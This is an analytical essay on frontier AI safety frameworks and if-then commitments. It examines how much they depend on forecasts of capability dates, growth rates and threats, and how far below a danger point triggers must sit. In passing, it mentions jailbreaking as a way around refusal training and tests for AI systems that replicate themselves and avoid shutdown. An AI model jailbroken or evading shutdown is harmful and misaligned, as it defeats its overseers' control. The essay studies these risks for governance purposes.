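# Do if-then AI safety commitments escape the need to forecast capabilities?

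## What is an if-then commitment, and what kinds of forecast might it need?

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if one of its future models turns out to have a given dangerous capability, named safeguards will be in place, and that it will hold back the model, or stop building it, until they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish documents built around such promises. Their titles vary, but they are generally called frontier safety frameworks, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper.

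### One commitment, taken apart

Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. A person with the right training could make some chemical and biological weapons on a modest budget, without especially rare materials. Few people have that training, and very few of them would want to use it this way. If an AI model could do the work of an expert adviser, anyone with access to it would no longer need the training. So a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice in making such a weapon, nobody will be able to get that guidance from it.

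The *threshold* in this commitment is the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous without added protection. Karnofsky, who calls it a tripwire, places it where the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep relevant expertise, and suggests that a "substantial chance" might be anything over 10 per cent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

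Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed that line. A decisive experiment would give one group of novices the model and some basic equipment, give another group only the equipment, and count how many in each group make and release the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers rely on *evaluations*, tests that approximate it at varying cost. Novices in a laboratory can attempt the hardest steps with a harmless pathogen. A human expert can play the part of the future model over a chat channel, which shows where novices get stuck and supplies transcripts for later automated tests. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably could not coach someone through making the weapon, but a model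 that does well may not be able to either.

That is why the *trigger*, the observable result that sets off the promised response, differs from the threshold. Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer, or safety margin, by acting when evaluations show that the dangerous capability is fairly near. The width of that buffer is a matter of judgement.

The example requires two *safeguards*, because either alone would fail. First, a determined person using the model must reliably fail to extract the advice, even by "jailbreaking", which means wording requests to get around the model's training to refuse. Second, terrorists must be highly unlikely to get a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can undo that training.

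Under the *pause clause*, a developer that cannot provide this protection should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first signs that the threshold is close. This makes sense because the developer would not be allowed to keep the finished model.

An *escape clause* may release the developer from these commitments. In Karnofsky's version, the company may stop following them if a rival that does not share them is close to building more capable models. He argues that if only careful companies pause, careless ones could take the lead.

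### From proposal to law

The first such documents appeared in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out what a good commitment should contain. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models and was then called ARC Evals, asked for limits, protections, evaluations and a planned response, which cover most of the components described above. It also asked for accountability, meaning that outsiders can check whether a company keeps its word and that the company does not rewrite its promises hastily. METR's escape clause was stricter than Karnofsky's later one. A developer invoking it would first have to exhaust the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR hoped that companies would try out methods that regulators could later adopt,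 and did not expect voluntary promises to suffice.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy a week before METR's post. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* records that Anthropic was the first company with a policy of this kind. The policy was modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter protections at each step up in capability. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in each of four areas of risk. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" after mitigation, or further develop one that still scored "critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" but left the company to choose the safeguards for them case by case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since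 revised their frameworks.

Also in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They promised to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Legislators have since written such frameworks into their rules, but they mostly leave the contents to developers, who still set their own thresholds under all of the rules below. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, explain in it how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI,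 which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter write a framework and submit it to the European Commission's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

A company's legal framework may also be separate from its best-known policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, is voluntary and notes that the company deals with SB 53's requirements separately. It differs considerably from earlier versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company no longer promises to pause regardless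 of what its competitors do. It now lists its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Version 3.4 seems to have remained current into late autumn, since *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article in the newsletter Future Shock, still linked to it as Anthropic's policy on 12 November. The policy may soon change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety measures and a report on where the company stands against its policy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* mentions possible policy updates that Anthropic discussed in its IPO prospectus. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026),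 wrote that the company had taken first steps towards a stricter regime that it hoped "to formalize over time".

### Date, rate and threat

According to Karnofsky, an advantage of if-then commitments is that adopting one "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent". People need only agree that certain situations would call for certain protections if they arose, so those who expect the danger soon can sign the same text as those who expect it late or never.

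This claim is narrower than it may look, because "imminent" refers only to dates. A commitment could do without agreement on dates and still depend on other kinds of prediction. The second half of the claim relies on one, since people can agree that a situation would call for protection only if they already share some view of what would happen without it. Whether if-then commitments escape the need to forecast therefore depends on what is being forecast, so it helps to consider dates, rates and threats separately.

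A *date forecast* predicts when a capability will arrive, and a person's "timeline" is a set of these forecasts. Karnofsky describes how a company might use its commitment for planning. The company expects models with the dangerous capability in N years, so it assigns enough people now to have jailbreak-proof restrictions and strong security ready by then. The forecast is useful for planning, but the commitment does not depend on it. If the company predicts ten years and the capability arrives in two, the safeguards are still required, and the company has to pause if it does not have them.

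Anthropic's published safety goals show how planning can still involve dates when nobody states a forecast. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target of 1 January 2027 for an internal method of finding jailbreaks as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic rewards for reporting them. The company finished the work in October 2026. The goal was partly to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than those it could then simulate. Anthropic did not say when it would need such defences, but a company that chooses 2027 over 2030 for this work presumably has some idea of when it will need the result.

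A *rate forecast* predicts how fast capability will grow over a coming period, such as the months until the next round of tests or the time it takes to build a safeguard. Anthropic has made a rate forecast part of its threshold for treating AI research as dangerously automated. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with the automation of research plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the old pace. This is a steeper condition than it sounds because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's illustration, a year of ordinary progress brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate would bring a roughly 81-fold improvement (nine times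 nine) in a year.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met. According to Zinner, who quotes the company's filing with the American securities regulator, it based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A forecast therefore set off the trigger. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

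There had also been a dispute about the rate already achieved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. METR could examine Anthropic's figures on that question, but the public has much less information about the November decision. Zinner points out that the filing does not name the future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the speed-up they are supposed to bring.

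Projecting a rate of progress from today's models to a known threshold gives a date. But people can agree on roughly how much a model could gain in the next six months even if they disagree about how far away the threshold is or whether progress will last another decade. A six-month forecast is also far easier to check against experience than a thirty-year one. This is the best reason to think that the if-then form makes the forecasting problem smaller, though some forecasting remains.

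A *threat forecast* predicts which capabilities will lead to which harms, and how large the harms will be. In the weapons example, it is the hypothesis that would-be attackers lack expert advice, so a model that could supply it would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. Tests of the model alone cannot establish this. They may show that it answers an expert's questions correctly, but not that a novice with correct answers would succeed in the lab. Karnofsky acknowledges this gap and suggests that the trials with human advisers might give evidence on whether the basic account of the danger is right. He also allows that factors outside AI matter, since tight enough control over key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make the weapons infeasible even for someone with an expert's help. Two people could therefore agree on when a model will match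 a human adviser, and on how quickly it will get there, and still disagree about whether the commitment is worth making.

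## How can people who disagree about timelines accept the same commitment?

METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023 with two opposed groups in mind. Some people thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted measures such as a moratorium on its development. Others thought it was too early to worry about catastrophic capabilities, and that developers had to keep building more advanced systems to understand where any danger would come from. METR argued that both groups could support a policy that made further development depend on test results, provided the evaluations were sufficiently accurate. Development would stop if the tests revealed dangerous capabilities, as supporters of a moratorium wished, and continue if they did not.

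According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, people who think a dangerous capability is imminent would expect an if-then commitment to produce important safeguards soon. People who think the capability is very far off, or will never come, would expect the commitment to amount to little beyond running evaluations. Each side finds the terms acceptable on its own forecast, so neither has to persuade the other.

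People also usually find it easier to give up something they may never have than something they already have. A company can therefore agree more easily to stop if a future model proves dangerous than to stop now, which would mean giving up existing products and research. Someone convinced that today's methods will never lead to a dangerous model can sign, believing the condition will never be met.

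People who think AI is very dangerous can also support if-then commitments. METR credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the thinking behind its proposal. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he called the risk from rapid AI development very large and said that a durable, global and well-enforced pause, covering computing hardware as well as AI models, would reduce it by more than even very good company policies could. But he thought such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk, and did not want it to be the only option. He believed that conditional commitments could secure most of the benefit and make sense to people with a broader range of views. He estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. His main concern was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

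### Contingent contracts

Negotiation theorists have long recommended a similar device, the contingent contract, in which the parties' obligations depend on a future event. Suppose a founder wants to sell her company and expects sales to double next year, while the buyer expects them to stay flat. No single price looks fair to both. But they can agree on a modest price now and a further payment if sales double. Both are content with these terms because the founder expects to receive the further payment and the buyer doesn't expect to make it.

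David Lax and James Sebenius, in their 1986 book *The Manager as Negotiator*, treated differing forecasts as one source of mutual gain in bargaining. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended contingent contracts in a 1999 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Betting on the Future". They pointed out that these contracts can also expose bluffing, since a seller who does not believe his own forecast will not want his payment to depend on it. Similarly, an AI developer that says dangerous capabilities are decades away should lose little by promising to stop if they appear sooner. If it refuses, it may be less sure than it claims, or it may distrust the test.

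Unlike the founder and the buyer in the company sale, the parties to an if-then commitment could share a forecast and still want the commitment, because both want the safeguard if the danger arrives. The founder and the buyer need the contingent payment only because they disagree. If they had the same forecast, they would settle on a price. The parties to an if-then commitment can make the deal because they agree about what to do if the danger arrives, however likely they think it is.

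In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related kind of settlement, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a particular outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. For instance, one person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another for its possible use in medicine, and both can vote for the same nature reserve. Similarly, someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears rogue AI systems can both support better protection of model weights.

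Sunstein also observed that people can accept a general principle and still disagree about what it requires in a given case, which is a danger for if-then commitments. Almost anyone would sign a promise to stop if a model is "dangerous", since each signatory can decide later what the word means. Karnofsky's threshold for weapons advice is more specific, so it leaves less room for such disagreement. More exact wording makes signatures better evidence of real agreement, but it may also make them harder to collect.

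### A worked example

Suppose two parties are considering a three-year commitment. One thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a dangerous capability will arrive in that time. The other, a sceptic, puts the chance at 5 per cent. They agree on everything else. If the capability arrives, a safeguard costing 10 will avert harm that both value at 100. For now, assume that the safeguard can be ready at once and that the test for the capability always gives the right answer.

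If the capability arrives, the safeguard brings a benefit of 100 and a burden of 10, for a net gain of 90. If it does not, there is no gain or loss. The commitment is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 to the party who expects the capability soon, and 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 to the sceptic. Both values are positive, so both parties accept. In this simple case, their forecasts affect how much they value the commitment but not whether they accept it, as long as each gives the capability a probability above zero.

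The parties may disagree if the commitment also has a cost that they must pay immediately, whatever happens later. The sceptic will accept only if this cost is below 4.5, while the other party would pay up to 72, so at a cost of 5 only the other party would accept.

| Arrangement | Value at an 80% chance | Value at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the safeguard only if the capability arrives | +72 | +4.5 |
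| The same, plus 5 spent now on testing | +67 | −0.5 |
| Build the safeguard now, at a cost of 10 | +70 | −5 |

Every real commitment has some up-front cost, including the cost of the evaluations that Karnofsky expects sceptics to tolerate. That cost is much larger if a safeguard takes so long to build that work must start before the trigger fires. In the last row of the table, which shows this case, the safeguard still costs 10, but the sceptic refuses because they would have to pay before knowing whether anyone will need it.

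This brings back the date forecast, but in a weaker form. Building the safeguard now is justified if the capability has at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within the three years, since 0.1 × 100 equals the cost of 10. One party could put the chance at 15 per cent and the other at 80, and they would still agree to start. They only have to agree on whether the chance reaches the threshold, which falls as the stakes rise. If the safeguard would avert harm worth 1,000, even a 1 per cent chance would cover its cost, and the sceptic at 5 per cent would agree to build it now. Disagreement about dates is therefore the greatest obstacle when preparation is expensive relative to the harm it would prevent.

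### What the parties must still share

The example assumes that both parties value the averted harm at 100, and that value is a threat forecast. If the sceptic instead valued it at 8, the safeguard would cost more than it saved, and he would oppose it even if certain the capability would arrive next week.

The parties must also trust the test. Suppose it never misses the capability but gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the capability is absent. The two parties will interpret an alarm differently, because Bayes' rule combines each party's prior forecast with the new evidence. The party who began at 80 per cent will be about 98 per cent sure that the alarm is genuine, while the sceptic, who began at 5 per cent, will be only about 34 per cent sure.

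With a safeguard costing 10, this does not matter, because a 34 per cent chance of averting harm worth 100 is worth about 34. But suppose the response costs 40, as a long pause might. With a perfect test, both parties would agree to it, since 100 exceeds 40. With the imperfect one, the sceptic would value the response at about 34 after an alarm and want to do nothing. The date forecast, which the commitment was supposed to make irrelevant, affects the decision again because the test makes errors. METR recognised the underlying problem, warning that it was "not assured" that anyone could build measures that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

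Who runs the test also matters. Bazerman and Gillespie advised using contingent contracts only where both parties can observe the outcome and neither can secretly influence it. A developer that tests its own model sees the results first, chooses how hard to look for the capability, and stands to lose if the trigger fires. People who expect the danger soon therefore have reason to ask for outside testers. Sceptics do too, if they suspect a company would welcome an alarming result as evidence that its product is powerful.

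Finally, the parties must believe that the developer will respond as promised. This matters much more to the party who expects the capability soon. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer will keep its word, the commitment's value to that party falls from 72 to 36. Its value to the sceptic also halves, but he loses only 2.25 because he never expected the promise to be triggered.

Doubt about whether the developer will keep its promise also affects what the worried party should ask for. Building the safeguard immediately would be worth 70 to that party. A campaign for this with better than about a 51 per cent chance of success would be worth more than a conditional promise with an even chance of being kept. So people with short timelines should accept the compromise only if they trust the promise or have little hope of getting anything stronger. Christiano had little hope of getting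 a global pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, which gives people some reason to discount such promises.

### An experiment in disagreement

The agreement argument assumes that people with very different expectations would treat the same test results as important. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some evidence on this. It had earlier run a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting skills, debated threats to human survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

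To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. They found the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

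The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

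This stubbornness may not be limited to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics had generally not found theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if years of further progress produced no such finding. This supports METR's original argument, since people who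 could not persuade each other about the risk still accepted a dangerous-capability test as relevant evidence.

But the effect was small. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. That is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one, so an actual discovery could move people by more. The researchers describe a hypothetical sceptic whose estimate starts at 1 per cent and who sees a 20 per cent chance that some test will reveal a danger. The sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4 per cent if the test revealed the danger and fall to about 0.4 per cent if it did not. The researchers counted a question like this as relatively informative, yet a positive answer would still leave the sceptic far below the concerned group.

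People can agree on a response without agreeing on the size of the risk, so the persistent gap does not by itself defeat the case for if-then commitments. Participants in the study were asked what they believed about the year 2100, but not which promises they would sign. One sceptic said that policy should be the same whether there was a 1 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, because both were far too high. In the terms of the worked example, the stakes are so large that both forecasts fall on the same side of the line. Other sceptics might disagree, however, and the group's median estimate was well below 1 per cent.

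The sources of the disagreement are more troubling for the argument. The two groups were almost equally confident that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, with the median sceptic putting the chance at 90 per cent and the median concerned participant at 88. They disagreed about later developments, such as when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. But they also disagreed about threat forecasts, which a conditional promise does not settle: how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

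The groups also wanted different evidence. The cruxes that mattered most to the concerned participants tended to involve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. A trigger that would convince the sceptics might therefore fire later than the concerned group thinks safe. This suggests that people on both sides could endorse capability testing and still have trouble choosing a trigger. The study had only 22 participants, all recruited because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how common this difficulty is among the executives and legislators who decide on real commitments.

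### A compromise with whom?

Early supporters described these policies as a robustly good compromise between people with different views of AI risk. Some people who wanted development to stop immediately said this was false, since they themselves opposed the policies. They argued that the supporters had compromised with people more optimistic than themselves and ignored everyone more pessimistic. The supporters replied that they had done this deliberately because, given the politics of the time, they thought progress depended on winning over people who wanted less caution. The critics answered that a proposal could hardly be a compromise if it left out one whole side of the argument.

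The objection is partly right, and supporters concede some of it. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky accepts that the framework probably cannot be conservative enough for some people who consider the risks huge and imminent. He says it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model has a dangerous capability, and a model may gain new abilities after its release as people find better ways to use it. Someone who gives these possibilities enough weight will not accept that a reassuring test result makes it safe to continue, and so may reject the commitment even if they share METR's view of the threat.

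Christiano makes a similar concession in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He notes that a more pessimistic person might expect at least a 10 per cent risk of global catastrophe even if every developer adopted a very good policy, and he thinks people can reasonably complain that a private company imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not behaving responsibly. A commenter on his post went further, arguing that the whole approach assumes companies can manage the risk of further scaling, which many opponents deny.

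Other critics feared that a modest agreement would replace a stronger one. METR revised its post in October 2023 after readers worried that it might seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause, if one were achievable. Supporters generally answered that it was better to accept an improvement, openly call it insufficient, and keep pressing for more. Christiano expected company commitments to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had believed the opposite. His support therefore rested partly on a political forecast. Legislators in California and New York have since required developers to publish frameworks, as he might have hoped, but they let developers set their own thresholds, which is much closer to what his critics feared.

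## How far below the danger point must a trigger be set?

Karnofsky left the width of the safety margin to judgement, but a trigger must fire early enough for the developer to respond before its models reach the threshold. The margin therefore has to be at least as large as the growth in capability between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards start to work.

### A formula for the margin

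Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that a developer tests its models every *I* months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger on one test, so nobody reacts until the next test, *I* months later. The developer then takes *R* months to interpret the result and decide what to do, and a further *L* months, the lead time, to build the safeguards. By then *I* + *R* + *L* months have gone by since the reassuring test, and capability has doubled (*I* + *R* + *L*)/*d* times. The safeguards are in time only if capability is still no higher than the danger level. The highest trigger that meets this condition is:

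trigger = danger level ÷ 2^((*I* + *R* + *L*)/*d*)

The safety margin is the factor by which the trigger sits below the danger level. If capability doubles every four months and the whole process takes eight, it will double twice, so the trigger must be at a quarter of the danger level. The trigger must be lower still to allow for measurement error. If a test might detect only half of what a model can do, the developer should halve the trigger again, to an eighth of the danger level.

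The formula contains no date, so the same trigger works whether models reach the danger level in 2027 or in 2050, as long as capability grows no faster than expected in the final months. To that extent, Karnofsky's claim holds. But *d* is a forecast of how fast capability will grow, and because it is in the exponent, errors in it have large effects. If capability grows twice as fast as expected, the developer has to square the margin, for example from fivefold to 25-fold.

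### What METR's doubling times imply

The time horizon is a convenient measure for trying out the formula because METR publishes its doubling times. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with a new set of tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including Anthropic's, are about four months.

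Suppose that danger begins when models can complete 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. Time horizon is only an illustrative measure of danger, because a long horizon is not dangerous in itself and the ability to help someone build a weapon might grow at a different rate. Suppose also that tests are three months apart, a decision takes one month and the safeguards take twelve, for a total of 16 months. If the time horizon doubles every 207 days, the margin is a factor of about 5 and the trigger sits at 31-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, the margin is 16 and the trigger is 10 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the margin is 44 and the trigger is 3.6 hours.

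If the developer assumes the wrong rate of progress, the safeguards could be ready too late or much too early. If it sets the trigger at 31 hours and the horizon doubles every 89 days, models go from 31 hours to 160 in about seven months. The safeguards could arrive nine months late, when capability would be almost nine times the danger level. If the developer instead sets the trigger at 3.6 hours and progress follows the slower trend, the safeguards will be ready at least 21 months before anyone needs them.

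The choice of test also affects the estimated rate. METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and its new tasks gave 131 days, even though mostly the same models were tested on both. In the example, switching to the new tasks would by itself raise the margin from about 8 to 13.

Progress may also have sped up recently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR investigation that drew on Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons sped up by the same factors, a margin of 5 chosen for the earlier pace would have to grow to between 8 and 125.

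Outsiders would struggle to narrow that range. An earlier Anthropic document reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's central figure on the same kind of index rose to 1.9 because it included unreleased models. According to Infobae, Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Specialists had expected less acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger thezvi notes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the usual charts overstate progress because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He points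 to OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, where the horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

So two well-informed people could agree on the danger level, the test schedule and the lead time, and still want triggers that differ almost ninefold.

### What a pause changes

If the developer stops development once it has confirmed that the trigger has fired, and resumes only when the safeguards work, capability doesn't grow while the safeguards are being built. *L* therefore drops out of the formula, and the margin has to cover only the wait for the next test and the time taken to decide.

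| Doubling time | Margin without a pause | Trigger without a pause | Margin with a pause | Trigger with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 5× | 31 hours | 1.5× | 107 hours |
| 4 months | 16× | 10 hours | 2× | 80 hours |
| 89 days | 44× | 3.6 hours | 2.6× | 62 hours |

With a pause, the highest trigger is only 1.7 times the lowest, so the dispute over rates hardly matters. The parties could settle on 62 hours. Someone who expects slow growth would think that trigger about five months too early, but accepting it would be a much smaller concession than accepting 3.6 hours instead of 31.

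A pause also makes mistakes about the rate less dangerous. The developer that sets its trigger at 31 hours and then sees the horizon double every 89 days could keep working while it builds the safeguards, but a pause clause would require it to stop shortly before its models reached 160 hours and then wait about nine months. Without the clause, it would spend those months with dangerous models and inadequate protection. The company still needs a rate forecast to estimate how long a pause might last, but with the clause, a bad forecast delays the company instead of exposing everyone else to the danger. The commitment therefore replaces the forecast mostly through the pause clause.

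It also matters which activity is stopped. Withholding a model from release is enough if the danger is that customers will misuse it. But development has to stop if the danger comes from the company merely having the model, because someone might steal its weights or it might cause harm inside the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight.

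Anthropic's policy now allows it to keep going because a rival has. If it does, the formula must include the lead time again. In the example, the same protection would then require a margin of 5, 16 or 44, and somebody would have to forecast the rate to choose among them.

Even a firm pause can replace the forecast only under strong assumptions. The formula describes a single developer. If a close rival keeps going, models at the danger level will arrive anyway, at a pace the pausing company does not control. The paused model's weights must also be safe from theft, since a thief could continue training it. The model must gain little from better prompts or new tools after development stops. And capabilities must grow smoothly enough that no model crosses the whole margin between one test and the next.

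Measurement becomes the larger problem once the margin is this narrow. The METR paper found that horizons at 80 per cent success were roughly five times shorter than those at 50 per cent. If a commitment specified a horizon in hours but no success rate, its trigger would be ambiguous by a factor of roughly five, which is more than any of the margins with a pause. In their latest update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

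### The margins developers have chosen

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the "effective compute" at which a model would reach the level of concern. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. The margin was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and then analyse the risk.

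This closely matches the version of the formula with a pause. The lead time doesn't matter, and because a test is due whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, however long that takes, most of the need to forecast the growth rate disappears. The rate matters only for the remaining factor of 1.5 (six divided by four), which has to cover growth during testing. In Anthropic's more recent illustration of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a factor of 1.5 would last about two months. At double that pace it would last about one month, and a single large training run might use it up sooner.

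Anthropic explained why the sixfold margin should be larger than the fourfold interval, but not why the interval should be fourfold or how it would know that a given test result lay a factor of six below the danger point. To know that, it would need to predict how a dangerous ability grows with effective compute in models that nobody has trained yet. In case it was wrong, Anthropic said it would immediately restrict access to the weights and consider deleting them if a model passed the real threshold during training.

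Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a different kind of margin for automated AI research. The threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Well below it, the company set a checkpoint at the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time its models reached the checkpoint, so this margin also had to cover some of the lead time. If the researcher's job is comparable to a 160-hour task, the checkpoint is 20 to 80 times lower, about as far down as the most cautious trigger in the example. Anthropic did not make this comparison or derive the checkpoint from a rate of progress. It did require informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full round of testing, and hoped eventually to make them reliable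 enough for judgements about risk.

When it launched its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) committed to testing models often enough to have warning before one reached a critical capability level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach such a level before the next assessment. Google may test more often, or move these thresholds, if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Google thus acknowledges that the buffer depends on the rate of progress, but it gives no figure for either, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the buffer is adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, considers it an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

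OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "indicative thresholds", test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. These scores serve more to detect the capability than to warn that it is near, and the framework attaches no numerical margin to them. For AI self-improvement, however, the "High" level serves as an early warning of the "Critical" one. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety work that Critical will require. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how quickly models move from High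 to Critical, which OpenAI does not estimate.

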